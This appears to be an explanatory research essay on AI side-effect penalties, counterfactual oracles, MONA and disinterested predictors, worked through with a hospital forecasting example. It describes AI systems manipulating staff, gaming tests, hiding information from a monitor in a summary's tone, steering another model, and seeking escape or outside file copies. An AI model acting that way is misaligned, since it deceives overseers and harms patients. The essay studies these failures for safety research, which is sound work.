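So a large part of an AI's effect can pass through the person who supervises it. It is unclear how often this happens outside the simulation, because the clinician was also a computer program and the researchers kept only failed cases in which one change would have made a very large difference.

They tested the choice of ordering in a simpler environment, where six agents move across a network and the true values are known. A wrong ordering sometimes led to large errors. In the sepsis simulation, five other randomly chosen orderings gave similar results, which is encouraging, although nobody knows the true values there.

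### The Shapley value

The follow-up paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024), by Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, divides the whole effect. In one simulated case, the patient died after the clinician accepted the AI's advice at step 10. If the clinician had chosen vasopressors instead of ventilation, the patient would have had an 82% chance of survival. Of those 82 percentage points, about 37 come from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and about 45 from changes in the patient's condition.

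These parts add up because the formula extends Pearl's result and measures the second part in the reverse direction. The formula therefore attributes any interaction to the patient's condition. In the ward example, the same rule would attribute 6 patients to the staff and 24 to everything else.

The paper then divides the 37 points between the clinician and the AI using the Shapley value, the averaging method that Turner thought a better penalty might use. In the ward example, the AI adds 4 patients if it is counted first and 24 if it is counted second, so its share is the average, 14. The staff add 6 if counted first and 26 if counted second, so their share is 16, and the two shares add up to 30.

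With n participants, the share of participant j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

S is a group of participants that doesn't include j, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the effect when only that group responds. The sum runs over all such groups. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before j.

The main argument for this method is that it is the only one that satisfies four conditions at once. The shares add up to the total, a participant who adds nothing gets nothing, and two participants who contribute equally get equal shares. The fourth condition is that a participant's share depends only on what that participant adds, and doesn't shrink when the participant adds more.

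Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the method on 8,728 alternative decisions from 600 failed sepsis treatments. When they measured the effects through the clinician and the AI separately, the sum differed from the joint effect by as much as 95%. The Shapley shares always added up to the joint effect, as the mathematics guarantees.

A test in another environment shows a problem for AIs that act by sending text. A language model, the planner, gives instructions to two simulated robots that collect and deliver objects. The researchers forced one robot to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the planner responded by telling the robot to deliver it to a different place. The planner's share of the resulting effect was zero, because its instruction changes nothing unless the robot moves, and the calculation credits those moves to the robot. The hospital AI is in the same position because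 it only sends text. A designer could instead measure the total effect of the planner's instruction, but that total again includes everything the robots do because of it.

### Charging an AI for its share

Suppose a penalty counts only the hospital AI's Shapley share of what staff do. In the original table, the staff's reactions require both the AI's message and someone to act on it. If one manager acts, the AI's share is half of the reactions, which is the same as setting w to 0.5. The discouraging note then still scores better than the plain forecast.

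The AI's share also depends on how many people are involved. Suppose the hospital can restrict admissions only if all 19 of its managers agree. The AI is then one of 20 necessary participants and is penalized for 10 of the 200 units. At μ = 1, restricting admissions scores 12 − 1 − 10 = 1, while the plain forecast, which one manager acts on, scores 10 − 1 − 10 = −1. Restricting admissions now scores higher because more people had to agree to it.

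Persuading 19 managers is harder than persuading one, and this may be the hospital's best protection, but the penalty doesn't create that difficulty. If any one of the 19 could restrict admissions alone, the AI's share would be 19/20, or 190 units. An AI with this penalty would therefore prefer plans that require many people's consent over plans that any one of them could carry out.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines how agents should choose their strategies if they know how responsibility will be divided. This question arises for any penalty based on shares of responsibility, because an agent trained on the penalty learns how it works.

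A simpler test is to remove one participant and see whether the harm still happens. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed system for investigating failures of AI agents, records enough detail to replay an incident with one or more agents silenced. If two agents could each have caused the harm alone, silencing them one at a time would clear both, so *HANSARD* also silences all the agents together and compares the results. It warns that this comparison does not show how much harm each agent caused. The test would also be hard to apply to the hospital, because nobody can replay how the managers responded.

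Dividing an effect into shares doesn't change an agent's incentives if every share still counts toward the agent's reward or penalty. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) uses Shapley values to spread the credit for an outcome over the successive actions that led to it, and proves that the best policy stays the same. A penalty based on shares changes the AI's behavior because it leaves out the people's share, and the Shapley conditions don't require a designer to leave that share out.

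### Training an AI as if it could not influence people

If the penalty leaves out staff reactions (w = 0), the AI can still gain two points by persuading managers to restrict admissions. Another approach also removes the effect of that persuasion from the task score.

In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) give the example of a system that chooses which posts to show people and earns points for clicks. It could get more clicks by changing users' opinions, so the researchers propose scoring it on the clicks it would get if users kept their original opinions.

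They say that an agent has a control incentive on a variable if its decision can change its expected score through that variable. This is Pearl's indirect effect again, with the agent's own score as the outcome instead of the state of the world. In a diagram of causes and effects, the incentive is possible only if a chain of arrows leads from the agent's decision, through the variable, to its score. Scoring the agent on the original opinions breaks the chain. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, describes the agent as "imagining that it cannot influence" the variable.

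A commenter on a later critique of this idea described a case that we can put into numbers. The system shows a user five posts in a row, and the user leaves the site at the first one they don't click on. They click on each cat post with probability 0.5. They click on the first panda post with probability 0.4, but if they read it, they like pandas enough to click on all the rest. Five panda posts get 2 clicks on average and five cat posts get about 0.97, so an ordinary system shows pandas. If the system has to assume that the user's opinion of pandas won't change, it predicts only about 0.66 clicks from the panda posts and shows cats.

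Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this into a general method. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs may be an example. The agent then chooses its action a to maximize

U(a, Z₀)

where U is its score and Z₀ is the value that the delicate part would have had if the agent had taken some default action. Ordinary training would use the value that results from a. To estimate Z₀, the designer can simulate a trustworthy default policy, predict how the delicate part usually changes by itself, or keep it fixed at its present value. This is much like choosing a baseline for a side-effect penalty.

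In the simplest test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with the new objective evaluates its plans as if the person would stay where they are, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, however, the agent takes the short path and benefits from their absence.

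In the hospital, the designer could treat the admissions policy as delicate. The AI would then judge persuasion as if managers would admit patients as usual, so it would expect an accuracy score of 10 instead of 12. With w = 0 and μ = 1, the plain forecast, the discouraging note and the persuasion all score 9, so the AI gains nothing by steering the staff in either direction.

But the three options only tie, so anything else that affects the score can break the tie. Suppose a more detailed layout makes the forecast 0.1 points more accurate but alarms managers so much that they turn patients away. The AI will choose that layout, even though it gains nothing from the managers' reaction. If the penalty counted human reactions in full, the AI would avoid that layout.

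Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that influence nobody aimed for is unlikely to do harm. They tested the method on a simulated recommender system whose users become more interested in whatever they see. It slowed the change in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations changed users' tastes somewhat. The earlier penalty on preference shifts would discourage such changes whether or not the system gained from them. Farquhar and colleagues add that a designer can show instability by finding an example, but that proving stability seems hard.

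Armstrong and Gorman (2021) argue in *Counterfactual control incentives* that the incentive itself can remain. In their example, an AI chooses opponents for new players of a mobile game and earns points when the players spend money. If a new player loses to an expert with an expensive mace, the player comes to believe the mace is better than a cheaper sword, although the two are equally good. The designers therefore tell the AI to assume players' opinions of the weapons don't change.

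However, watching the expert also teaches the player how to use a mace. In the AI's data, the players who overrate the mace are the same ones who have learned to use it, so the AI can't tell whether the opinion or the skill leads to the purchase. If it attributes the purchase to the skill, it will keep choosing opponents with maces. A hospital AI could make the same mistake if restricted admissions always came with empty waiting rooms. It might assume the policy wouldn't change but still expect the waiting rooms to empty, and so expect persuasion to improve its accuracy.

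A commenter suggested having the AI also assume that the player's skill doesn't change, but warned that each added variable makes the AI worse at its actual task. In another comment, a member of the team behind the original proposal agreed that an agent can influence something as a side effect even when it has no control incentive on it. The team changed the term to "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong thought the problem was worse, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating people on purpose.

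A more recent training method, *MONA* (2025), removes incentives based on when effects occur. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control everything that later affects its reward. MONA limits this incentive to the immediate result of the agent's action and an overseer's approval of that action. The agent would gain nothing from what hospital managers decide next week, but it could still gain by impressing the overseer today.

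### From a share to a charge

A designer who could measure exactly how much of an effect passed through people would still not know how much of that part to count against the AI. In the sepsis case, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the clinician should perhaps bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10. The clinician could have foreseen how the treatment would affect the patient, but might not have been able to predict how the AI would respond, especially if this version was new to them. A clinician who had worked with the same AI for years might deserve all of the blame, even though the measured effects would be the same.

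People also seem to treat cause and blame as different questions. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated an AI 73 on average for causing an outcome and the human involved 60. The average blame ratings were 65 for the AI and 62 for the human, a difference small enough to be chance. Both kinds of rating varied a great deal between versions of the scenario, so these averages don't give a general rule for converting one into the other.

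In the original hospital table, 20 of the plain forecast's 21 units of effect, or about 95%, pass through staff. When the AI persuades managers to restrict admissions, the figure is 200 of 201, or more than 99%. A designer who used these percentages to decide how much of each effect to count against the AI would treat the two options almost identically.

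## Designs that avoid asking whose act it was

Three designs try to keep an AI from misusing people's reactions without anyone having to decide how much of people's behavior to attribute to the AI. Attainable utility preservation penalizes an agent for changing its own abilities rather than for changing the world. A counterfactual oracle earns its score only when nobody reads its answer. MONA fixes the reward for an action before later events can affect it. All three weaken the AI's incentives to be useless and to do damage through people, but people can still use an honest answer to do harm.

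### Penalizing changes in the agent's own abilities

Later in 2018, Turner came to think that the dilemma in the post on clinginess came from defining impact as "effects on the world". Turner proposed measuring instead how much an action changes what the agent itself could achieve, across many different goals, if it tried. In simple form,

penalty for action a = average over goals i of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

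Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could achieve goal i after taking action a, and Qᵢ(nothing) is how well it could achieve that goal after doing nothing. Gaining an ability counts as much as losing one.

In one of Turner's examples, an agent can knock over a bucket and paint a square of floor, or it can enter a closet through a one-way door. The four goals are to have the square painted, to have it unpainted, to be in the closet and to be outside it. Painting rules out one goal, so the penalty is 1/4. Entering the closet rules out two, because the agent can no longer paint the square or get out, so the penalty is 1/2.

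Turner expected even a random set of goals to work for an advanced agent, because resources and influence help with almost any goal. An agent that acquires them changes its ability to achieve many goals at once.

Suppose that over several weeks the hospital AI gets a porter to do whatever it asks. We score, from 0 to 1, how well the AI could achieve each of four goals within a day. The porter's help raises the score for moving supplies from 0.1 to 0.9, and the scores for unlocking a ward and for copying the AI's files to an outside computer from 0.1 to 0.7. The score for sending a forecast stays at 1. The average change is 0.5, which is large on this scale, and it would be the same whether the AI persuaded, bribed or threatened him.

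Suppose the AI publishes a design for a cheaper hospital bed, and thousands of hospitals build it. A penalty that counted every human reaction would be enormous. But Turner's penalty would be close to zero, because the AI can do nothing afterwards that it couldn't do before. The AI would therefore have no reason to withhold the design, or a cure for cancer. In these cases, Turner's penalty avoids both faults.

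The monthly forecast is a harder case. Once staff rely on it, the AI could fill or empty a ward by sending a false number, even if it never does. It couldn't do this before, so the penalty counts their trust as a gain in the AI's power. That seems reasonable for a safety measure, but it also gives the AI a reason to keep staff from trusting it too much, which it could easily do with a discouraging note.

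Influence that the AI already has causes the opposite problem. Suppose one message would make the managers restrict admissions and another would make them stop. The AI could send the first message tomorrow instead of today, so sending it today hardly changes what the AI can achieve. That message therefore gets about the same penalty as the plain forecast and scores two points more, as it did when the penalty ignored human reactions.

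The patients who are turned away have lost some ability to get what they want. But the formula measures the AI's abilities, which Turner used as a stand-in because people's abilities are complicated to calculate. Turner mainly wanted to prevent catastrophes, and accepted that a badly designed agent would do small bad things instead of big ones. One hospital's admissions policy is probably small in this sense.

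Turner tested the penalty in seven small grid worlds, including the Sushi case. A version that learned by trial and error had trouble in two of them, because it couldn't compare the results of waiting for more than one step. This would be a serious limitation for an AI that sends messages, since people usually take longer than one step to react.

Turner thought the penalty gave agents no general reason to stop people from doing things, but also listed ways agents could game it. One was to reduce how strongly people react to the agent's plans. The proposed remedy was an extra penalty, large enough to rule out any action that doesn't help with the agent's task more than doing nothing would. This extra penalty would apply to a discouraging note sent separately from the forecast, but not to one in the same message, because the message as a whole raises the accuracy score.

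Turner foresaw this difficulty with actions that bundle several things together. The suggested fix was for the agent to follow the plan that would be best for its task if there were no penalty, and to stop when that plan's impact becomes too large. In the hospital example, that plan is to restrict admissions.

### What people do with a low-impact AI's results

Somebody asked Turner whether the idea of low impact fails if people use the results of a low-impact AI's experiments to build a high-impact AI. Turner thought it didn't, because by the end of the experiments the AI has not changed what people are able to achieve, and if they later build something dangerous, "that seems 'on us.'"

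This is puzzling, because people usually run experiments so that they can do things they couldn't do before. A commenter distinguished two ways of calculating what people can achieve. The first is what they could achieve if they might take any action at all, in which case they might have built the dangerous AI by luck without any experiments. The second is what they could achieve given how they are likely to behave, and the experiments might change that a great deal. The commenter took Turner to mean something close to the first, but thought the second would matter for an AI assessing its own impact.

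Turner replied that this was a way of understanding low impact, not a proposal for what an AI should calculate. By then he was not optimistic about using explicit low-impact objectives to design such AIs. The view that later use is "on us" also resembles the legal rule that a free and informed act breaks the chain of causation. That view is a judgement about blame, so it depends on whose act it was, which the penalty was supposed to make irrelevant.

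The formula contains no rule about people, which some critics saw as its weakness. One commenter described how an agent could use Armstrong's subagent loophole to get goal i achieved without being penalized. The agent builds a subagent slightly worse at i than itself and releases it. The commenter thought the loophole existed because the penalty treats people and subagents alike. Removing the comparison with doing nothing would close the loophole, but it would also give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming too good at goal i.

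A commenter expected that a robust penalty would need to encode more facts about the world. For example, if Carl, the son of Alice and Bob, breaks a vase, we need to know his age to decide who is responsible. Turner disagreed and called responsibility "a red herring" in measuring impact.

The objection seems at least as strong when the subagent is a person. If the AI convinces a health minister that every hospital should restrict admissions, and the minister then stops listening to it, the minister may change the whole country's hospitals while the AI's own abilities stay almost the same. In 2018, Turner expected that creating a powerful successor would be penalized about as much as being that successor. This is plausible if the successor takes over resources that the agent could have used, but not if it leaves them alone.

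### Later versions of the penalty

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes a version of Turner's penalty one of five ranked goals. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. From highest to lowest priority, the agent's goals are to wait for human approval, keep its off-switch working, tell the truth, avoid impact, and do its task. Each goal has enough weight that the agent won't sacrifice it for the ones below.

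Every subagent has to inherit all five goals, which deals with the loophole for software. A designer can't make a health minister inherit them.

Because truthfulness ranks above low impact, the hospital AI can't reduce its impact with a misleading note. Nayebi measures impact by comparing what the AI believes about the world before it acts with what it believes after the human replies. Low impact ranks above the task, so if the comparison includes the rosters, no gain in accuracy can justify a forecast that changes them. If it includes only things like whether the off-switch works, the AI can send the forecast, but it can also send a truthful argument for restricting admissions, provided the human approves it. Choosing what to compare therefore has much the same effect as setting the reaction weight.

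Nayebi's proofs leave that choice to the designer. They also model very little of what people do with advice, because the human in them can only reply ON or OFF.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* gives the designer still more freedom by replacing attainable utilities with any scoring functions the designer chooses. One function could measure whether patients get treatment, which would help in the hospital, but only because the designer had decided that treatment matters.

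Another option is to measure people's abilities instead of the AI's. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines human power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and proposes an AI that increases this power and distributes it fairly. Such an AI should favor the plain forecast over restricting admissions, because the forecast lets staff do more while the restriction reduces what patients can do.

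However, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which studies a similar objective, warns that the AI might manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to be paused. It adds that the AI would do these things only when they increased people's total power, so it is unclear whether they are undesirable. An AI with this objective might lie to the hospital's managers if the lie helped enough patients.

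### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke don't penalize side effects. An oracle is an AI that can act only by answering questions. They assume, as a worst case, that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. They then try to give it no reason to choose such an answer.

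Each time somebody asks a question, there is a small chance of an event called an erasure. If it happens, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and gives the oracle a score. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero and is shut down, and only then do people read what it wrote. Its reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't. F is the quantity being estimated, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule that gives the highest average score to an honest estimate. The oracle can be rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so it does best by predicting what will happen in that case.

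Suppose the hospital asks for a forecast of how many patients it will treat next month, and the forecast has a 1% chance of being erased. Without a forecast, the number will be 280 or 320 with equal probability. The forecast's score is 1,000 minus the square of its error. Managers who read a forecast treat it as a limit and stop admitting patients when they reach it.

| Answer | Average score if managers read it | Average score if nobody reads it | Expected reward for the counterfactual oracle |
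|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 1,000 | 200 | 2 |
| 300 | 800 | 600 | 6 |
| 320 | 200 | 200 | 2 |

An ordinary oracle, which is scored on what happens after people read its answer, can get the top score by answering 280, because the managers then make that number correct. Any lower number would score equally well, including zero, which would close the hospital. The counterfactual oracle reports the average, 300. It has no incentive to be vague or to discourage people from using the answer, since nothing readers do affects its reward.

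The answer should contain only what the automatic system scores. If the oracle could attach an argument for restricting admissions, the argument would not affect its reward, so nothing would stop the oracle from including it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies, using a small neural network to predict their profits. When nobody saw the prediction, the first company made 25, the second 24, and so on down to zero. When people did see it, each company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the prediction, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero in the cases where the prediction was erased before anyone read it. It did not fall to zero in the others, because the network was predicting the profits companies would make if nobody read the prediction.

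This is the first kind of question the oracle can't answer. It can't tell a company what profit to expect after publishing the forecast, or a hospital how many patients will come once staff have acted on the forecast. This limitation is an advantage for warnings, though. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when people ask about future risks, they want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them.

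The oracle also can't usefully answer a question that nobody checks in the erased cases. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure, without having seen the answer. For a new cancer drug, that could mean running a full clinical trial on a candidate the oracle might have called worthless.

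After an erasure, people must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle would then predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. As with the restarted AI, the hospital would actually have to go without a forecast that month.

The oracle also learns slowly from erasures. With a 1% chance each month, the hospital's oracle would receive about one score every eight years. The hospital could make erasures more frequent, but it would then go without forecasts more often. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a design in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning, so people can read every answer. The AI then needs a good model of what would happen without its answers, but it has no real erasures to check that model against.

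### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

The largest recent effort to build an indifferent predictor, Scientist AI, applies the idea to training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a system that estimates how probable statements are. It learns from a fixed collection of data, and its training never rewards it for what happens after people read its predictions. Developers are also not allowed to choose between saved versions of the predictor based on their accuracy after release, because that could favor a version that made its own predictions come true.

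The data also separate facts from claims. If someone wrote that a drug is safe, the system records that they wrote it and treats the drug's safety as a separate question. This is meant to make the predictor explain what people say rather than imitate people and their goals.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up at any level of training error, before training has favored any of them. The second is how much training might increase that share by accident. They argue that both numbers are small, because causing a serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards coordinating them.

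In one design, before releasing an answer, the system estimates how likely specific harms are with and without its release. If releasing the answer would raise the odds of harm by more than a set threshold, the system withholds it. Suppose an argument for restricting admissions would raise the chance that a patient dies for lack of a bed from 1% to 3%. That roughly triples the odds, so a strict enough threshold would block it. A plain forecast that lowered the chance to 0.5% would go through.

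This check counts harm that people do because of an answer, and nobody has to decide whose act it was. Unlike most side-effect penalties, it counts only changes for the worse, so it gives the system no reason to prevent sensible rostering. But someone has to specify which harms to check for, and may leave some out.

Predicting is also difficult when the answers influence events, because several answers may each come true if announced. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, when investors will also read the answer. An answer of 0.1 is correct because it keeps investors away, but 0.9 would also be correct because they would then invest. So would 0.8, though only precariously. The choice among these answers therefore determines the startup's chance of success.

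The counterfactual question has a single answer, but Heitzig objects that it is about the wrong world. When she asked, the founder knew she would read the reply, so a forecast for a world in which she never reads it may not help her much. Bengio and colleagues let the predictor model the effects of its own answers. If several answers would each come true once given, separate software chooses among them using explicit rules that people can audit.

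Heitzig prefers to have a mathematical rule fix in advance the range of values the oracle reports, so that the oracle has nothing to choose. The range must be the smallest set containing exactly the outcomes that could follow if people acted on any part of it. In simple cases, it runs from what would happen without information to the value the oracle would reach by repeatedly correcting its forecast for people's reactions. For the company that would have made 6, the corrected forecasts are 7.8, then 8.88, and so on, approaching 10.5, so the range would presumably be 6 to 10.5.

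A range can still influence people. If the founder's investors read "between 0.1 and 0.3", they may well decide not to invest. Heitzig accepts this, because people consult an oracle to be influenced by its answers, and wants only to prevent the oracle from choosing which way to influence them.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) removes the incentive by having two predictors answer the same question in a zero-sum contest. If the hospital scored two forecasters on the difference in their accuracy, restricting admissions would make both more accurate and leave the difference at zero. Neither would gain by arguing for the restriction, and the hospital could read every forecast.

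### Rewarding a step before anyone acts on it

The counterfactual oracle waits to see what happens but hides the answer. *MONA* lets people see the answer but doesn't wait. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action with the later rewards that it makes possible, but under MONA the action earns only

immediate reward + overseer's approval

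The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can consider effects far in the future, but the estimate must not depend on the action's actual results.

The researchers compared the two kinds of training in three settings. In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. It earned rewards for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. Across ten training runs, ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better code.

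The second setting is closer to the hospital case because a piece of text leads to a decision. The same kind of model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only its summary. The researchers constructed the data so that the applicant's cash flow gave the right decision 70% of the time and nationality 100%. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

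In all five runs, ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. For one Welsh applicant, who should get the loan, it described the finances favorably. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it presented the same figures as a cause for concern. The monitor penalized almost nothing. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

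In the third setting, an agent on a small grid earned 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and lost 0.01 points for each step. The task ended when a camera detected a block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead pushed one block in front of the camera and then scored twice, but the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the MONA agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but there was still a range of how far it could look ahead and do so without cheating.

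In one variation on the loan experiment, the researchers gave the summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the copy's loan decision as the approval, instead of asking for an opinion of the summary. Once the copy's decision affected the reward, the model being trained quickly learned to steer the copy through the summary's tone, even though the copy was a separate system that gained nothing from cooperating. This bears directly on human reactions because the copy was in the position of a hospital manager who reads a forecast and acts on it.

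Under MONA, the overseer would judge the hospital AI's message before any managers acted on it. If the overseer wants staff to use forecasts, a discouraging note gets less approval than a plain forecast. If the AI argues for restricting admissions, it gets no credit for the accuracy that the argument would later produce. The AI therefore avoids both faults to the extent that the overseer recognizes them.

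A model can still fool the overseer. A persuasive message is a single step, and *MONA* says its method doesn't prevent cheating within one step, such as telling users what they want to hear. Having better forecasters give the approval may not help either. *MONA* suggests that traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary, correctly predict a high reward, and so teach the model the trick. Similarly, a market on the accuracy of hospital forecasts would favor the message that gets admissions restricted.

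A more basic problem for a forecasting AI is that the overseer has to judge each forecast before anyone knows whether it is right. The AI learns to send forecasts that look right to the overseer, and it gets no extra reward for a better forecast that the overseer doesn't understand. *MONA* predicts a loss of this kind. When the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of its best moves looked like a blunder to experts, so training it on their approval would probably not have taught it that move. The hospital could reduce the problem by training the AI on past months, since no message the AI sends now can change how many patients came then.

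*MONA*, published in January 2025, proposed the method for AI whose strategies people can't follow. It did not recommend the method for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most cheating.

### When an honest answer does harm

An AI with no reason to cause harm can still give an answer that leads people to cause it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical center that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The center uses a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumor is growing, and decides to treat only the patients expected to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so the center stops treating them. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients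 would have benefited most.

Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumor. When the center treats everyone, 60 patients with slow tumors and 40 with fast ones survive for six months. Without treatment, only 20 of the patients with fast tumors survive that long. Using the model therefore means that 20 fewer patients survive for six months, although its predictions were correct when the center adopted it.

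The center's usual checks would make the model look better than before. With these invented numbers, a common measure of how well a model separates survivors from non-survivors rises from 0.60 to about 0.71, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The gap between the two patient groups widened because the center stopped treating one of them.

A counterfactual oracle would give the same predictions. If nobody reads its answer, the center goes on treating everyone, and 40% of patients with fast tumors survive. The oracle correctly reports 40%, and the doctors wrongly conclude that treating these patients is futile. To find out whom radiotherapy helps, they would need to ask how long patients live with and without it. The oracle could learn to answer that only if the center treated some patients and not others in the erased cases.

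MONA would do no better unless the overseer knew more than the doctors. Experts had advised the center to treat fewer patients, and giving priority to those with the best prospects sounds sensible, so an overseer might well approve the prediction and the plan based on it. Limiting the AI's foresight would not correct that mistaken approval.

Bengio and colleagues exclude this kind of case from their guarantee, which doesn't cover honest mistakes or people's deliberate misuse of honest predictions. Their check for harm would catch it only if the predictor had learned how fast-growing tumors respond to radiotherapy.

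A side-effect penalty that counted every reaction would count the withdrawn treatments, and might stop the AI from giving the prediction. But it would penalize a prediction just as heavily if it led doctors to withdraw treatment from the right patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in the setting they study, a model whose probabilities are accurate both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions, because using it has changed nothing. To choose a safe model, a medical center therefore has to compare how patients fare when doctors use it with how they fare when doctors don't, rather than check whether its predictions stay accurate.
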